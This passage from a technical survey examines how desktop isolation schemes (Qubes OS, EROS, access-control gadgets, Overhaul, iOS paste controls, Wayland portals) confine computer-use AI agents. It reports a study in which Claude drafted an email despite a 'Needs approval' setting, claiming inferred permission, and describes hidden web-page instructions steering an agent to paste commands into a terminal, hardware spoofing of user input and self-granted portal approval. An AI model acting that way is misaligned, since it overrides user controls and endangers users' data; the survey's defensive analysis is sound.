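4. The user presses Ctrl+V to paste the figure into the cell.

An attacker who controls the browsing qube can't start this transfer. The daemon responds only to keys pressed on the dom0 desktop, and a synthetic Ctrl+Shift+C inside the qube reaches only the qube's own X11 server. The attacker also can't choose the destination or read the work qube's clipboard.

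However, the attacker controls what leaves the browsing qube. When the daemon requests the clipboard, a compromised qube can supply a shell command instead of the figure. The notification shows only the size of the text, so the user might notice a long command in place of a six-digit number but not a changed digit. If the user pastes the command into a terminal in the work qube, pastejacking works much as it does on any other desktop.

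The text could also be junk designed to exploit a bug in the receiving program. The guide therefore advises users to copy only from more trusted qubes to less trusted ones. The revenue figure goes in the opposite direction, as would most of the work an isolated agent hands back to its user.

By default, a new window receives keyboard focus as soon as it opens, so a malicious third qube could intercept a paste by opening a window just before the user presses Ctrl+Shift+V. The same attack works on typed text, but a paste can reveal a whole password before the user has time to react. Users can change the focus setting, but the Qubes OS project has not confirmed that this stops the attack in every case.

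Administrators can restrict the global clipboard by policy. SecureDrop Workstation, a Qubes-based system that newsrooms use to handle material from anonymous sources, disables it for all its qubes by default, according to SecureDrop's *Managing clipboard access*.

File transfers use a separate mechanism, and a bug in it shows how much damage a small opening into dom0 can do. Qubes OS's *QSB-118* (2026) explains that when a user copied a file from dom0 to another qube, the receiving qube sent back a confirmation. If an error occurred, the confirmation included a file name, which dom0 put into a shell command that displayed the error message. The code removed some characters from the name but left those with a special meaning to the shell, so an attacker in the receiving qube could run a command in dom0 and take over the whole system. The developers fixed the bug in August 2026.

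### What the separation costs

Copying text between qubes takes four key combinations instead of two. The project's guide says the process "might look complicated at first glance" but becomes quick with practice. In *Bad UX is Bad Security*, a talk on designing Qubes OS, Marczykowska-Górecka acknowledged that practice also weakens the protection, because the extra step becomes nearly as automatic as ordinary pasting. The extra step still prevents other qubes from silently reading the clipboard, even when the user isn't paying attention. Marczykowska-Górecka pointed to the clipboard policy as a guard against careless transfers.

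Some of the friction came from conflicting keyboard shortcuts rather than from security. Voit complained in *Qubes OS* (2017) that the default terminal already used Ctrl+Shift+V for its own paste command. To paste into it, users had to open a second application in the same qube, make the transfer there and switch back to the terminal. Users can now change both global shortcuts.

The global clipboard carries only plain text, so images must be transferred another way. This matters for coding agents such as Claude, which accept images from the clipboard. *SideKernel* (2026), a paper on a macOS sandbox for coding agents, includes image sharing among the things to test in a sandbox and cites a survey in which users found moving files in and out cumbersome.

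In Qubes OS, a video-call program can capture only the windows in its own qube, so it can't share the whole desktop.

Running several virtual machines also takes a fairly powerful computer. Qubes OS's *System requirements* lists 6 GB of memory as the minimum and recommends 16 GB, along with 128 GB of storage and Intel integrated graphics. Nvidia graphics cards may need a lot of troubleshooting. The project recommends against AMD processors because their security updates often arrive late.

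In the summer of 2026 the project surveyed 1,855 people, of whom 1,322 were current users. Marczykowska-Górecka (2026) summarizes the main complaints in *Results of Qubes OS User Survey 2026*: the system can be "extremely annoying to configure", it lacks graphics acceleration, and compatible hardware is scarce and increasingly expensive. More than 60% of current users described themselves as IT professionals and 5% as journalists. Ura Design had identified journalists as a group that needs strong security but lacks the technical expertise for Qubes OS. Participants chose to take part, so the survey doesn't measure how many people tried the system and gave up.

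Confusing controls can also undo the protection. Prototype Fund's *Security vs Usability* describes an old device menu whose entries were so close together that users often attached a device to the wrong virtual machine.

### An agent in one session or one qube

An agent confined to one EROS session would see only its own windows. It couldn't operate a browser and a spreadsheet through screenshots and clicks, even if it had started both programs, because each would have its own session. To copy a revenue figure from the browser to the spreadsheet, it would need separate capabilities to read the page and write to the cell. EROS therefore suits agents that call tools better than agents that use a computer the way a person does.

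In Qubes OS, a computer-use agent can work normally as long as everything it needs is in its own qube. The user could put the browser and spreadsheet there and keep the password window and the open terminal in other qubes. The four questions then have these answers:

| Question | Agent with one EROS session | Agent in its own qube |
|---|---|---|
| Can it read the keystrokes of the password? | No | No, unless a window from its qube takes the focus |
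| Can it see the password window? | No | No |
| Can it read the clipboard? | Only what the user pastes or drops into its window | Its own qube's clipboard, including anything the user sends there |
| Can it get text into the terminal? | Only if the user transfers it | Only if the user transfers it, but it can open another terminal in its own qube |

Bugs can temporarily break this isolation. Qubes OS's *QSB-111* (2026) disclosed that the screen lock sometimes very briefly let keystrokes through to the application that had been active before locking. If that application was in the agent's qube, the agent could have received part of the user's login password.

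The hidden instructions on the web page could still do harm, because the agent can run the command in a terminal in its own qube. The command would have access to every file and login there, and to the network if the qube has a connection. Users in the forum thread *How can i securly(albeit comparatively) use Claude , Claude code on QubesOs?* said that damage from a coding agent stays inside the qube, but all the data in it is exposed. Keeping the qube nearly empty reduces the risk but makes the agent less useful.

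Both systems prevent an agent from authorising a clipboard transfer by imitating the user's input, whereas the browser's gesture rule treats an agent's click as the user's. An agent in a qube can press Ctrl+Shift+C without moving anything to the global clipboard, and an EROS program can't produce the keystroke that authorises a paste. The protection in Qubes would disappear if someone ran the agent in dom0 to let it work across the whole desktop.

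Some Qubes users have started building ways for agents to work across several qubes without that much power. *Autonomous AI agents inside a Qubes-isolated sandbox* (Schose, May 2026) describes a project that lets an agent create and manage qubes tagged "ai-managed". Only dom0 can apply the tag. If the agent asks about any other qube, it gets the same "not found" reply whether or not the qube exists. Files move between tagged qubes without the usual confirmation dialog, so the agent can do a long job without interrupting the user. Schose built the software with AI help and asked other forum members to look for mistakes in the design.

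*A Reasonably Secure Agentic System*, another forum design, lets an agent request a few predefined actions in the user's own qubes, such as preparing an email draft in the work qube. If a compromised agent made a request, dom0 would show the user a prompt. This design gives the agent access to more of the user's real work than Schose's, but its safety depends on the user reading each prompt.

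## Access granted by the user's own click

Permission prompts often ask users to confirm what they have just made clear. Someone who picks a spreadsheet in a file dialog has already shown which file the program needs, so a prompt for access to it is redundant. Yee (2004), in *Aligning Security and Usability*, proposed that systems infer authorization from such acts of designation, in which the user selects a particular thing. EROS and Qubes OS do this for the clipboard, where the keystroke that requests a transfer also authorizes it. Other designs apply the idea to files, cameras and the screen.

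### The powerbox

In *The Structure of Authority*, Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro (2005) explain the principle with two Unix commands that copy a file. In `cp foo.txt bar.txt`, the program `cp` receives two names, so it needs access to every file the user might name. In `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the shell opens both files and gives `cat` only their file descriptors. The same remedy works for Hardy's compiler.

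A powerbox does for graphical programs what the shell does for `cat`. It is a trusted file dialog that runs outside the application and has access to all the user's files. When the user chooses Open, it shows the files and passes the application only the one the user selects. The user takes the same steps as with an ordinary dialog.

Polaris, an experimental system from HP Labs, brought click-based access to unmodified Windows programs. It ran each application in a separate account that started with almost no authority. If the user double-clicked a spreadsheet or selected it in a file dialog, Polaris gave Excel access to that file. According to Miller and colleagues, people who used Polaris regularly left macros enabled because a malicious macro could no longer reach their other documents.

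### Gadgets that carry permission

People already choose files in a dialog, but there is no equivalent dialog for a camera or a clipboard. In *User-Driven Access Control*, Roesner, Kohno and colleagues (2012) addressed this with access-control gadgets, buttons and similar controls that the system places inside an application's window. They built the gadgets into ServiceOS, a research system that isolates applications from each other.

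In this design, each kind of resource has a resource monitor, a privileged program that controls all access to it. An application that needs a photo reserves a spot in its window for the camera gadget, which is a button. The camera's monitor draws the button, and the application can't alter its pixels. When the user clicks it, the event goes to the monitor, which takes the picture and passes it to the application. Clicking an identical copy drawn by the application doesn't give it access to the camera.

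A hostile application could still try to trick the user into clicking a real gadget by disguising it or moving it under the pointer. The kernel, the core of the operating system, therefore deactivates a gadget whenever something covers any part of it. The gadget must also have stayed fully visible in the same place for at least 200 milliseconds, which gives the user time to react. An advertisement inside a news application can't use gadgets unless the news application allows it, because users might think they were giving access to the news application.

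Input counts only if it comes from a physical device, such as a mouse or touchscreen, and no application can generate input for another. The kernel also recognises certain key combinations, so pressing Ctrl+V authorises a paste without a gadget.

A grant can last for four different lengths of time:

- **One-time access** covers a single item. The monitor hands over the photo or the pasted text immediately, so the application can't save the permission and use it later.
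- **Session access** lasts until the user ends it or closes the application. A navigation program might read the user's location this way.
- **Scheduled access** follows conditions that the user sets in advance, such as a backup every 12 hours.
- **Permanent access** needs no further action from the user. The monitor can require an extra confirmation before granting it, and the user can revoke it in a control panel.

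Roesner and colleagues checked the design against 631 published vulnerabilities in Chrome and Firefox. Seventy involved access to the user's resources, such as files and saved form data, and the design would have prevented 61 of them. It did worst on vulnerabilities where one application passes harmful content to another, such as a script hidden in pasted text, and would have prevented one of those eight. A gadget confirms that the user pasted but does not check the text, so pastejacking would still work.

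The team also studied 100 popular Android applications, which at that time received permanent permissions at installation, and found that 91 needed access only in direct response to a user's action. With scheduled gadgets and some changes to how applications display data, only five would have needed full permanent access.

Many people already assumed that their computers worked this way. In a survey of 139 people, over 40% wrongly believed that applications could read the clipboard only when the user pasted. A second survey asked 186 people about cameras, text messages and location. Most said that an application should not be able to use any of these before they pressed the relevant button, though they worried less about location. About 80% of the participants in both surveys were men, so the results may not represent users in general.

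In EROS menus, the application draws the word "Paste" and the system controls only the cursor. One experiment exposed a weakness in this approach. Participants used copy and paste buttons whose labels could be false, while trustworthy text beside the cursor gave each button's real function. Most participants followed the false labels, and 87% of the attacks succeeded. Mentioning the cursor text in the instructions made no significant difference. This is good evidence for having the system draw the whole button.

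Applications can still trick users into granting access. A game of noughts and crosses could use location gadgets as its circles, or tell players to press Ctrl+V to win. The design also requires changes to every application, though these can be small. Microsoft Word needed an add-in of about 145 lines.

### Overhaul: two seconds after a real click

*Overhaul* (Onarlioglu, Robertson and Kirda, 2016) adapts the idea to Linux without changing any applications. Its modified system lets an application access the clipboard, screen, camera or microphone only if the application has just received input from a real keyboard or mouse.

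When the user presses Ctrl+V in a text editor, the X11 server checks that the keystroke came from hardware, then sends the kernel the editor's process number and the time. When the editor requests the clipboard's contents, the server checks with the kernel whether the editor has received real input within the last two seconds. If it has, the server returns the text. Otherwise, the editor gets an error. The limit is two seconds because a limit below one second could block legitimate requests.

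Many programs split their work among several processes, so a browser may receive a click in one process and open the camera from another. Overhaul therefore copies the time of the last real input from the process that received it to any process that it starts or sends a message to. Overhaul does the same for commands started from a terminal.

When Overhaul allows access to the camera, microphone or screen, it displays an alert for a few seconds. The alert includes a picture that the user chose earlier, which makes the alert harder to fake. Clipboard access triggers no alert, because people paste so often that the alerts would be a nuisance.

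Overhaul slowed the protected operations by at most just under 3% in tests that repeated them many times. In a user study, 46 computer science students made a Skype call on the modified system, and all of them found it identical to their usual experience. They then searched the web while a hidden program tried to open the camera. Overhaul blocked the attempt and showed an alert. Twenty-four students stopped to report it, 16 mentioned it when asked, and six noticed nothing.

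One of the researchers also ran homemade spyware on two personal computers for 21 days. It collected nothing on the computer with Overhaul, but on the other it recorded bank details from the screen and passwords copied from a password manager. The spyware ran in the background and never received a click, so this tested the kind of program Overhaul handles best.

Overhaul protects less well against a program the user is actively using, because it detects when a click happens but not what the click is for. If the user clicks the Bold button in a text editor, the editor can also read the clipboard or capture the screen for the next two seconds. Onarlioglu and colleagues acknowledge that gadgets give stronger guarantees and present the difference as a trade-off for compatibility with existing programs.

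### Pasting on an iPhone

Apple uses a version of this idea on iPhones. After some applications read people's clipboards without good reason, Apple first notified users of each read and then added a permission prompt, according to 9to5Mac. The prompt arrived in 2022 with iOS 16.

iOS 16 shows a permission prompt when an application reads the clipboard without the user choosing to paste. *UIPasteBoard's privacy change in iOS 16*, a developer's guide, lists three actions that avoid the prompt: choosing Paste from the text menu, pressing Command+V on a hardware keyboard, and tapping the system's own paste button. iOS treats each of these actions as the user's consent.

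The paste button closely resembles an access-control gadget. According to Apple's documentation, *UIPasteControl*, developers can choose the button's colours, its corner style and whether it shows an icon, text or both. Roesner and colleagues had found that this much freedom would cover most cases, since 73% of the comparable controls in their Android sample differed from a standard form only in colour or size.

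MacRumors' *Apple Executive Responds to Annoying iOS 16 Copy and Paste Prompt* (2022) describes users who at first saw the prompt every time they pasted something, which Apple said was not the intended behaviour. iMore's *iOS 16.1 fixes infuriating iPhone copy & paste permissions* reports that a software update fixed the repeated prompts. Apple then added a setting for each application with three choices: Ask, Deny and Allow. MacRumors' *iOS 16.1 Introduces New Copy-and-Paste Permission Settings on Per-App Basis* (2022) explains that Allow lets the application paste from other applications without asking again. Someone who chooses Allow to stop the interruptions therefore gives the application permanent permission instead of approving each paste.

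### Telling an agent's input from the user's

All of these designs treat input as evidence of what the user wants. A computer-use agent also produces clicks and keystrokes, so the system has to know where they came from. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) lists the failure to track the source of input as one of three properties that make attacks through the screen possible. It adds that people reviewing the logs later can't tell an agent's actions from the user's.

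An agent's click is also weaker evidence of intent than a person's. The survey cites tests in which agents clicked on hostile pop-ups 86% of the time on average, though a person would have recognised and dismissed them. Those agents are now old, but the protections built into gadgets would also suit newer agents poorly. The 200-millisecond rule works because people can notice a new button in that time, but an agent may still be working from an older screenshot and could click on a gadget it has never seen.

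Systems differ in how well they can identify input from software. Ordinary X11 lets programs create input in two ways. It marks events sent with the SendEvent request but not those sent through XTest, an extension for testing software. Overhaul changes the server so that it records which driver or extension produced each event.

| System | How it treats input created by software | Can an agent on the same computer pass for the user? |
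|---|---|---|
| Ordinary X11 | Marks SendEvent input but not XTest input | Yes, with XTest |
| Overhaul | Records the source of each event | No |
| ServiceOS | No application can create input for another | No |
| EROS | Ordinary programs cannot deliver input events | No |
| Qubes OS | Confines it to the program's own qube | No, unless the agent runs in dom0 |
| Web browsers | Detect clicks faked by a page's script | Yes, through the operating system or automation interface |
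| iOS | Does not let other companies' applications simulate input | No |

An agent running as an ordinary application in ServiceOS couldn't read the password's keystrokes, see the password window or type into the terminal. It would get the clipboard's contents only when the user pasted into its window. Overhaul is less strict. Typing a request to the agent gives it access to the screen and clipboard for two seconds, and Overhaul isn't designed to prevent keystroke recording or keep the agent from typing into a terminal.

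Even the stricter systems can identify only the device that sent the input, not who controls that device. *HIDAgent* (Bigham, 2026) uses parts costing less than $30 to make an AI agent appear to a phone or computer as an ordinary keyboard and mouse. It captures the phone or computer's video output and sends it to a separate computer, where a model such as Claude chooses the next action. In informal tests on Android, iOS, macOS and Windows, it completed some steps of common tasks.

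The iPhone needed the most preparation, since the user had to turn on two accessibility settings. After that, the agent could presumably press Command+V and paste without a prompt, because iOS accepts that shortcut from a hardware keyboard. Overhaul would also accept the agent's input, since it trusts any attached hardware. A web page can't plug in such a device, but once the user has, instructions hidden in a page can influence what the device types.

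Blocking all input from software would also interfere with developers' program tests and with accessibility tools, which often rely on such input to operate applications for people who can't use a mouse or keyboard.

### What a user authorises by delegating

A system that could identify every click an agent makes would still need a rule for what those clicks permit. In the spreadsheet example, if the system counts the agent's input as the user's and the hidden instructions cause the agent to press Ctrl+V in the terminal, that keystroke also authorises the paste. If the system doesn't count the agent's input as the user's, the agent can't paste the revenue figure into the spreadsheet without the user's help.

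Time limits also suit delegated work poorly. An agent that spends ten minutes on a task would lose Overhaul's permission almost immediately. Overhaul couldn't support even the delay timer in some screenshot tools, because the permission expired before the tool took the picture. Onarlioglu and colleagues consider the lack of support for scheduled and unattended programs a fundamental limit of user-driven access control. The scheduled and permanent gadgets in ServiceOS suggest that this limit is not absolute, but users can schedule access only for needs they know in advance.

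A request such as "Copy the revenue figure into the spreadsheet" doesn't fully specify the access either. Like `cp` when it is given file names, the agent needs access to everything the words might refer to, and then decides what they mean. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) argues that the agent's plan, not the user, determines which permissions a task needs, and that the plan changes along the way. Older access controls assumed that the possible requests were fixed in code the user trusted. Agents can then take privileged actions without clear evidence that the user wanted them, which *A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents* (2025) calls "delegation drift".

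Some designers try to infer permissions from the request itself. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and found five that predict the right policy from context, usually including the user's query. They saw similar behavior in a commercial chatbot, Claude, which created an email draft without asking even though it was set to "Needs approval". The browser's console showed that the system had marked the action as not requiring approval. When they asked why, Claude answered that it had inferred permission from their prompt.

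Inferring consent from a prompt is riskier than inferring it from a click on a gadget. A gadget has one fixed meaning that the user can see before clicking, but a model has to interpret a prompt and may misread it. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, let context inform a decision but not grant authority by itself. The software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also cared whether an action matched what they wanted, not only whether the rules allowed it.

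Designation can still work if it happens before the agent starts. The user could select the web page and the spreadsheet cell in a kind of powerbox, which would then pass the agent the two references that a strict capability design requires. *User Interactions and Permission Use on Android* supports this timing. It recommends separate authorization for background use and suggests that the best moment for it may be when an application launches. *Access Control for Agentic AI* adds a rule that data can't widen an agent's authority, so text on the web page could not give the agent access to the terminal. The user would have to make another selection for anything the agent needs later.

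## Linux desktops from X11 to Wayland portals

Linux users can run the same programs under either of two window systems, X11 or its successor, Wayland. X11, which dates from the 1980s, lets every program watch and control every other. Under Wayland, the compositor (the program that draws all windows on the screen and routes input to them) keeps programs apart. An agent that needs the screen or keyboard is supposed to ask a portal, a desktop service that gives an application a protected resource after the user agrees. Portals apply the powerbox idea to the screen, clipboard and keyboard as well as to files.

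### How one X11 program reads and controls another

An X11 server draws the screen and distributes keyboard and mouse input. Programs connect to it as clients and refer to each window by a number. The server checks whether a program may connect, usually by requiring a secret from a file that all the user's programs can read. Once connected, a client can make requests about any window. A window's number is not a capability, because a client can guess it or get a list from the server.

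Wiggins (1996), in *Analysis of the X Protocol for Security Concerns*, went through the protocol's 120 or so requests for the X Consortium, which then maintained X11, and worked out what a hostile client could do with each. Between them, the requests provide all four of the powers that matter on a desktop:

- To read keystrokes, a client can repeatedly ask which keys are down, or ask for the events that go to another client's window. It can also lay an invisible window over the other one, take the input and pass it on, so the program underneath keeps working.
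- The `GetImage` request returns the pixels of another client's window.
- The `ConvertSelection` request asks whichever program owns the clipboard to hand over its contents.
- The `SendEvent` request delivers an invented keystroke or click to another client's window. The receiving program can detect the forgery, but Wiggins warned that nobody could assume it would check.

None of this requires a software flaw or special skill. In a 2008 mailing-list thread, *Questions about the SECURITY extension, and X security generally*, a user reported that their first program written directly for X was a keylogger that read all keystrokes.

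### Why the X security extension did not solve this

The Consortium responded with the SECURITY extension, which divides clients into trusted and untrusted. Trusted clients keep all their powers. If an untrusted client requests information about a trusted client's window, the server is supposed to reply that no such window exists. The plan did not protect untrusted clients from each other, so Wiggins wanted to leave room for more groups later.

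The extension still has two groups. OSNews quotes Peter Hofmann, who tried it in 2025 and noted that an untrusted browser and an untrusted sandboxed program can spy on each other. One reply in the 2008 thread compared the arrangement to a multi-user operating system that allows only two users. Two groups would be enough to protect the user's programs from a single agent, as long as everything the agent opened was also untrusted. But two agents working for different people or on different tasks would still be exposed to each other.

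The bigger obstacle was that ordinary programs depended on the open access. Under X11, the program that supplies copied text writes it to a property of the receiving program's window, the kind of interference the extension was meant to block. Drag and drop in Motif, a common toolkit of the time, even drew into other programs' windows. Wiggins left these cases as open issues and hoped that a separate "security manager" program would help with clipboard transfers.

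Hofmann found that text copied in an untrusted program still can't be pasted anywhere else. Untrusted programs can use only two of X11's other extensions, so they lose 3D acceleration and display scaling, and keyboard layouts break. Firefox ran without trouble, but many other programs had problems. According to a reader's comment on LWN (2025), Debian for many years shipped a modified version of OpenSSH, a tool for working on remote computers, that did not apply the restrictions by default.

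In the *Securing X* slides, Packard considered stricter defaults, such as delivering input events only to the window's owner and turning off the extensions that create synthetic input, but noted that this "breaks accessibility". A secure desktop therefore needs a way for the user to allow exceptions for individual programs.

### What a Wayland program can see

A Wayland client draws its own surfaces and receives input meant for them. The core protocol has no request for reading another client's window or typing into it. Agents have used old automation tools such as xdotool to click and type under X11. On the GNOME desktop, these tools either do nothing or fail in confusing ways, according to Deskwright, a package that lets agents operate GNOME.

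Clipboard access on Wayland depends on keyboard focus. A Mozilla bug report quotes the rule that the compositor offers the clipboard's contents to a program just before giving it focus, and the offer ends when the program loses focus. Wayland's *Primary selection* applies the same rule to highlighted text, which Linux users can paste with the middle mouse button. A program also needs focus to put something on the clipboard. Frantzis had to account for this in *winewayland* when adding clipboard support to Wine, which runs Windows programs on Linux.

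This rule is weaker than the one in EROS, where a program gets the clipboard only when the user pastes. If the user copies a password and then clicks on the agent's chat window to type a message, the agent's program gains focus and can read the password, although the user pasted nothing. There is also an exception for clipboard managers, which keep a history of copied items. Wayland's *Data control protocol* lets a client manage the clipboard without focus, so an agent could do the same on a compositor that offers this protocol without restriction.

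Many older programs still run through Xwayland, an X11 server that is itself a Wayland client. Programs that share this server can spy on each other as before, but they can't reach native Wayland windows. At first, X11 programs that created input through the XTest extension stopped working. Newer versions of Xwayland request permission from the portal on the program's behalf, as Hutterer explains in *libei integrations in the XDG RemoteDesktop and InputCapture portals*. The user can then refuse, and gets some information about which program is sending the input. Debian added this to its development version in November 2025 (Astone, 2025, *Enable input emulation through XDG Desktop Portal*).

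### How an agent asks for the desktop

A computer-use agent needs to see the screen and send input, so on Wayland it has to get back some of what the compositor withholds. Flatpak's *Remote Desktop* describes the official route. Flatpak is a system for distributing sandboxed Linux applications, but programs outside its sandbox can use the portals as well. The program that runs the agent's tools goes through these steps:

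1. It calls `CreateSession`, which opens a remote-desktop session that does not yet give access to anything.
2. It calls `SelectDevices` to say which kinds of input it wants to send. The values are 1 for a keyboard, 2 for a pointer and 4 for a touchscreen, and the program adds them together, so 3 means keyboard and pointer. If it specifies nothing, it is asking for all of them.
3. To see the screen, it calls `SelectSources` in the ScreenCast portal, using the same session.
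4. To use the clipboard, it calls `RequestClipboard`. Flatpak's *Clipboard* requires this before the session starts, so an agent can't add the clipboard to a session that is already running.
5. It calls `Start`. The desktop normally shows a dialog in which the user selects the devices and screen content to share.
6. It reads the reply, which lists the devices the user allowed, any screen streams, and whether the clipboard is available.
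7. It calls `OpenPipeWireRemote` and receives a file descriptor for PipeWire, the Linux service that carries video and audio between programs. Images of the screen arrive through this connection.
8. It calls `ConnectToEIS` and receives a second file descriptor, through which it sends keystrokes and clicks using a library called libei.

The two file descriptors are close to capabilities, each for one kind of access. The user can also grant less than the agent requests, such as the screen without the keyboard, because the requests are separate.

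Libei carries finished input events, such as a key going down, and the compositor decides which virtual devices exist and when they may send events. The compositor can therefore tell the agent's input from the user's, which ordinary X11 could not do reliably. *RFC*, the mailing-list thread that introduced libei, gives the hypothetical example of a compositor that suspends synthetic input while a password prompt is open, but the portal doesn't require this. Applications receive the agent's clicks as ordinary Wayland events, so a browser would still treat them as the user's gestures.

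An agent needs a separate portal to read the user's own typing, even if it already has permission to type. Flatpak's *Input Capture* describes a service meant for sharing one keyboard and mouse among several computers. The application sets invisible lines on the screen, typically along an edge, and capture can begin when the pointer crosses one. The application cannot start capturing immediately. The compositor decides when the pointer has crossed a line, may filter the events, and can stop the capture at any time.

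Not every Linux desktop supports the full set of portals. ArchWiki's *XDG Desktop Portal* lists only GNOME and KDE Plasma, the two largest desktops, as supporting all four of Remote Desktop, Screen Cast, Clipboard and Input Capture. COSMIC and Hyprland let applications record the screen but have no Remote Desktop portal, so an agent there can use portals to see the screen but not to control the mouse and keyboard.

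At least one developer has built a computer-use tool this way. *I Built a Wayland-Native AI Computer Use Server Because Nobody Else Did* describes portal-use, which connects Claude Code and other AI clients to a GNOME desktop. In the developer's tests on a pre-release version of Ubuntu 26.04, portal-use took full screenshots, clicked at exact coordinates, typed and dragged. One of the harder bugs to find was that the compositor silently dropped all input the tool sent before the compositor had announced each virtual device and marked it as ready.

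### Persistence modes and restore tokens

A program can ask for a permission that outlasts the session. `SelectDevices` accepts three persistence modes:

- Mode 0, the default, saves nothing, so the dialog returns for each new session.
- Mode 1 keeps the permission while the application is running.
- Mode 2 keeps it until the user revokes it.

If the user agrees to mode 1 or 2, the reply to `Start` includes a restore token. The application can present this token next time, and the desktop can reopen the session without a dialog. GNOME's *Persistent remote desktop sessions* explains that on GNOME the token refers to a stored record of the shared screens and device types. According to Flatpak, the user sees the normal dialog again if the record is no longer valid, for instance because a shared monitor or window is gone or the user has withdrawn the permission.

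Each token is supposed to work once, and every new session returns a fresh one. A stolen copy would then become useless as soon as the real application used the token. In KDE's *Persistence in the remote desktop portal does not work across reboots*, a user reported that both GNOME and KDE seemed to keep using the same token. Szczygieł (2026), in *Remote desktop restore token is given when restore is unchecked*, found a more serious bug in KDE that let an application get a working token even after the user had unticked the box that allowed it. KDE committed a fix in May 2026, about ten weeks after the report.

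Neither of the longer modes fits an agent's work well. Mode 2 suits a remote-support program that does the same thing every time. An agent's next task may be unrelated to the one the user had in mind when granting permission, and a web page the agent visits months later could exploit that permission. Mode 1 is safer only if the application closes when the task ends.

The developer of portal-use found that on GNOME 46 to 50, a request for persistence could hang forever if the session combined screen capture with remote control. The tool now stops waiting after a time limit and continues without persistence. It runs in the background from login, asks for consent once, and keeps the session open until logout for any AI client the user connects. To the desktop, every command comes from portal-use, whichever client sent it.

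### What the dialogs cost

The permission dialog assumes that someone is sitting at the computer, but people who use remote-desktop software are often somewhere else. Sitter, a KDE developer, gives two examples. Someone who logs in to a home computer from a remote terminal and wants to turn on remote desktop has nobody there to click "Allow". Someone who plays games remotely may see the dialog repeatedly because Xwayland doesn't save the permission. An agent that works overnight would have the same problem after a restart.

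Repeated permission requests annoy people even when they are at the keyboard. In ConnectWise's *Linux client repeatedly opens GNOME Remote Desktop permission dialogs and ignores restore_token*, a user of remote-support software counted about eight dialogs on GNOME before the viewer became usable. The user traced the problem to the client, which kept creating sessions and closing them immediately, so a better client would have prevented most of the dialogs. In KDE's *“Remote control requested” dialog is unclear and re-appear at seemingly random times*, a user couldn't work out the meaning of a checkbox for restoring future sessions.

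According to a reply to that complaint, KDE saves permissions under the application's ID, but the portal sometimes fails to find the right ID, depending on how the program was started. Flatpak supplies an ID for each sandboxed application. Outside a sandbox, any information about which program is making a request is unreliable, according to the thread that introduced libei. Many agents run as ordinary programs started from a terminal, so the desktop may be unable to save the user's answer or tell the user for certain which program is requesting control.

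Accessibility tools are a harder case because a person who can't use a mouse may need such a tool to click on the dialog that authorises it. Hutterer lists assistive technologies and virtual keyboards among the possible uses of libei that nobody has fully worked out.

The best-known protest came from Nick Bolton, the founder of Synergy, a program that shares one keyboard and mouse among several computers. In *Plans for Wayland permission dialogs*, Bolton (2025) describes seeing the dialogs hundreds of times on some days while testing changes, and having to switch keyboards each time to click "Accept". As a "peaceful protest in code", Bolton wrote a small tool, accept-portal-dialog, that accepted the dialogs automatically, but urged people not to use it because it would make them less secure.

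Bolton also admits to often accepting the dialogs without checking which application made the request, an example of permission fatigue in someone who knows exactly what the dialogs are for. The tool also shows that a program can answer the dialogs, which means they are not a trusted path.

Some of the pressure has since eased. The day after Bolton's post, an update reported that Deskflow, the open-source project behind Synergy, could now use restore tokens when receiving input from another computer. The Input Capture portal, which Synergy needs on the computer with the physical keyboard, did not yet support them. Flatpak's *xdg-desktop-portal 1.21.1*, released in 2026, added that support, according to its release notes.

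### Permission before anyone asks

KDE now lets users approve an application in advance. Sitter added a table to the store where the portals keep permissions, and a user can enter an application's ID there with one command. The portal then skips the dialog for that application. A KDE developer called the feature "semi-hidden" in KDE's *Make it possible to select screen(s) to share in xdg-desktop-portal*. In the forum thread *How to permanently give an application access to Remote Desktop on Wayland?*, a user reported still getting the dialog after entering the command for the remote-desktop program RustDesk. Another member guessed that running the command as administrator had saved the permission for the wrong account.

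*Configuring Portal Permissions in Plasma* (Redondo, 2025) describes a settings page in Plasma 6.5 that lists each application's saved sessions, including what the application can record and control, and lets the user revoke them. The page also has a switch to approve remote control in advance. Before this, Redondo writes, permissions that people granted would "disappear into the void". Bolton reported in August 2025 that Red Hat engineers, including Hutterer, were working on a common version in the portal software itself, so that users of other desktops could also give trusted applications lasting access and revoke it later.

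Advance approval works when nobody is at the computer to answer a dialog, and it lets the user decide at a calm moment instead of in the middle of a task. But it moves the weak point to the command that grants approval. That command shows no dialog, so an agent that can already run commands under the user's account could presumably enter its own ID. KDE's approval is also broad, because it covers remote control by an application and has no field for the task or the windows involved.

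### What the grant gives back

The table applies the four questions to an agent that runs as an ordinary program. In the last column, the user has allowed the agent to use the keyboard, pointer, clipboard and whole screen.

| Question | X11 | Wayland, no grant | Wayland, whole-desktop grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can it read the keystrokes of the password? | Yes | No | No, that would need Input Capture |
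| Can it see the password window? | Yes | No | Yes, though the password probably shows as dots |
| Can it read the clipboard? | Yes, at any time | Only while one of its windows has keyboard focus | Yes |
| Can it get text into the terminal? | Yes | No | Yes |

A whole-desktop grant thus gives the agent back three of the four powers. The user can withhold some of them, but not all of these choices work as they appear to. Refusing clipboard access has little effect if the agent has the keyboard and screen, since it can still paste the contents and read them on the screen. Sharing only the spreadsheet's window hides the password window but doesn't confine the agent's typing to the spreadsheet. The portal's keyboard calls specify a key but no window, so the keystrokes go to whichever window has focus, which may be the terminal.

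The dialog therefore lets the user choose which kinds of access to grant, but the spreadsheet task requires limiting the agent's typing to one window. The compositor could enforce this limit because it tracks which window has focus and which input comes from the agent. However, the portal gives the user no way to request it. Qubes OS achieves the effect by running the terminal in a different virtual machine.

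The portals have also had flaws. In 2026, Flatpak's *xdg-desktop-portal 1.22.1* fixed a bug that let a malicious sandboxed application redirect copied or dragged data to itself by predicting a key. But an agent outside a sandbox has less need of such bugs. Hofmann notes that keylogging is only one of many concerns when a program has full access to the user's files and network. Such a program could, for example, edit the file of commands that a terminal runs when it opens. Some agent tools also bypass the portals by using lower-level input devices, so the operating system has to enforce the limits by running the agent in an account or sandbox without access to those devices.

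## Windows sessions and execution containers for agents

Windows can run an agent under its own account in a separate session, or restrict it inside the session where the user is working. A separate session gives the agent its own desktop and clipboard. An agent in the user's session can more easily use the user's files and tools, so it needs finer rules about what it can access. Microsoft previewed the separate session for its own Copilot agent in late 2025. In June 2026 it published Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), an open-source toolkit meant to give other developers both options.

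### Where the clipboard and the keyboard belong

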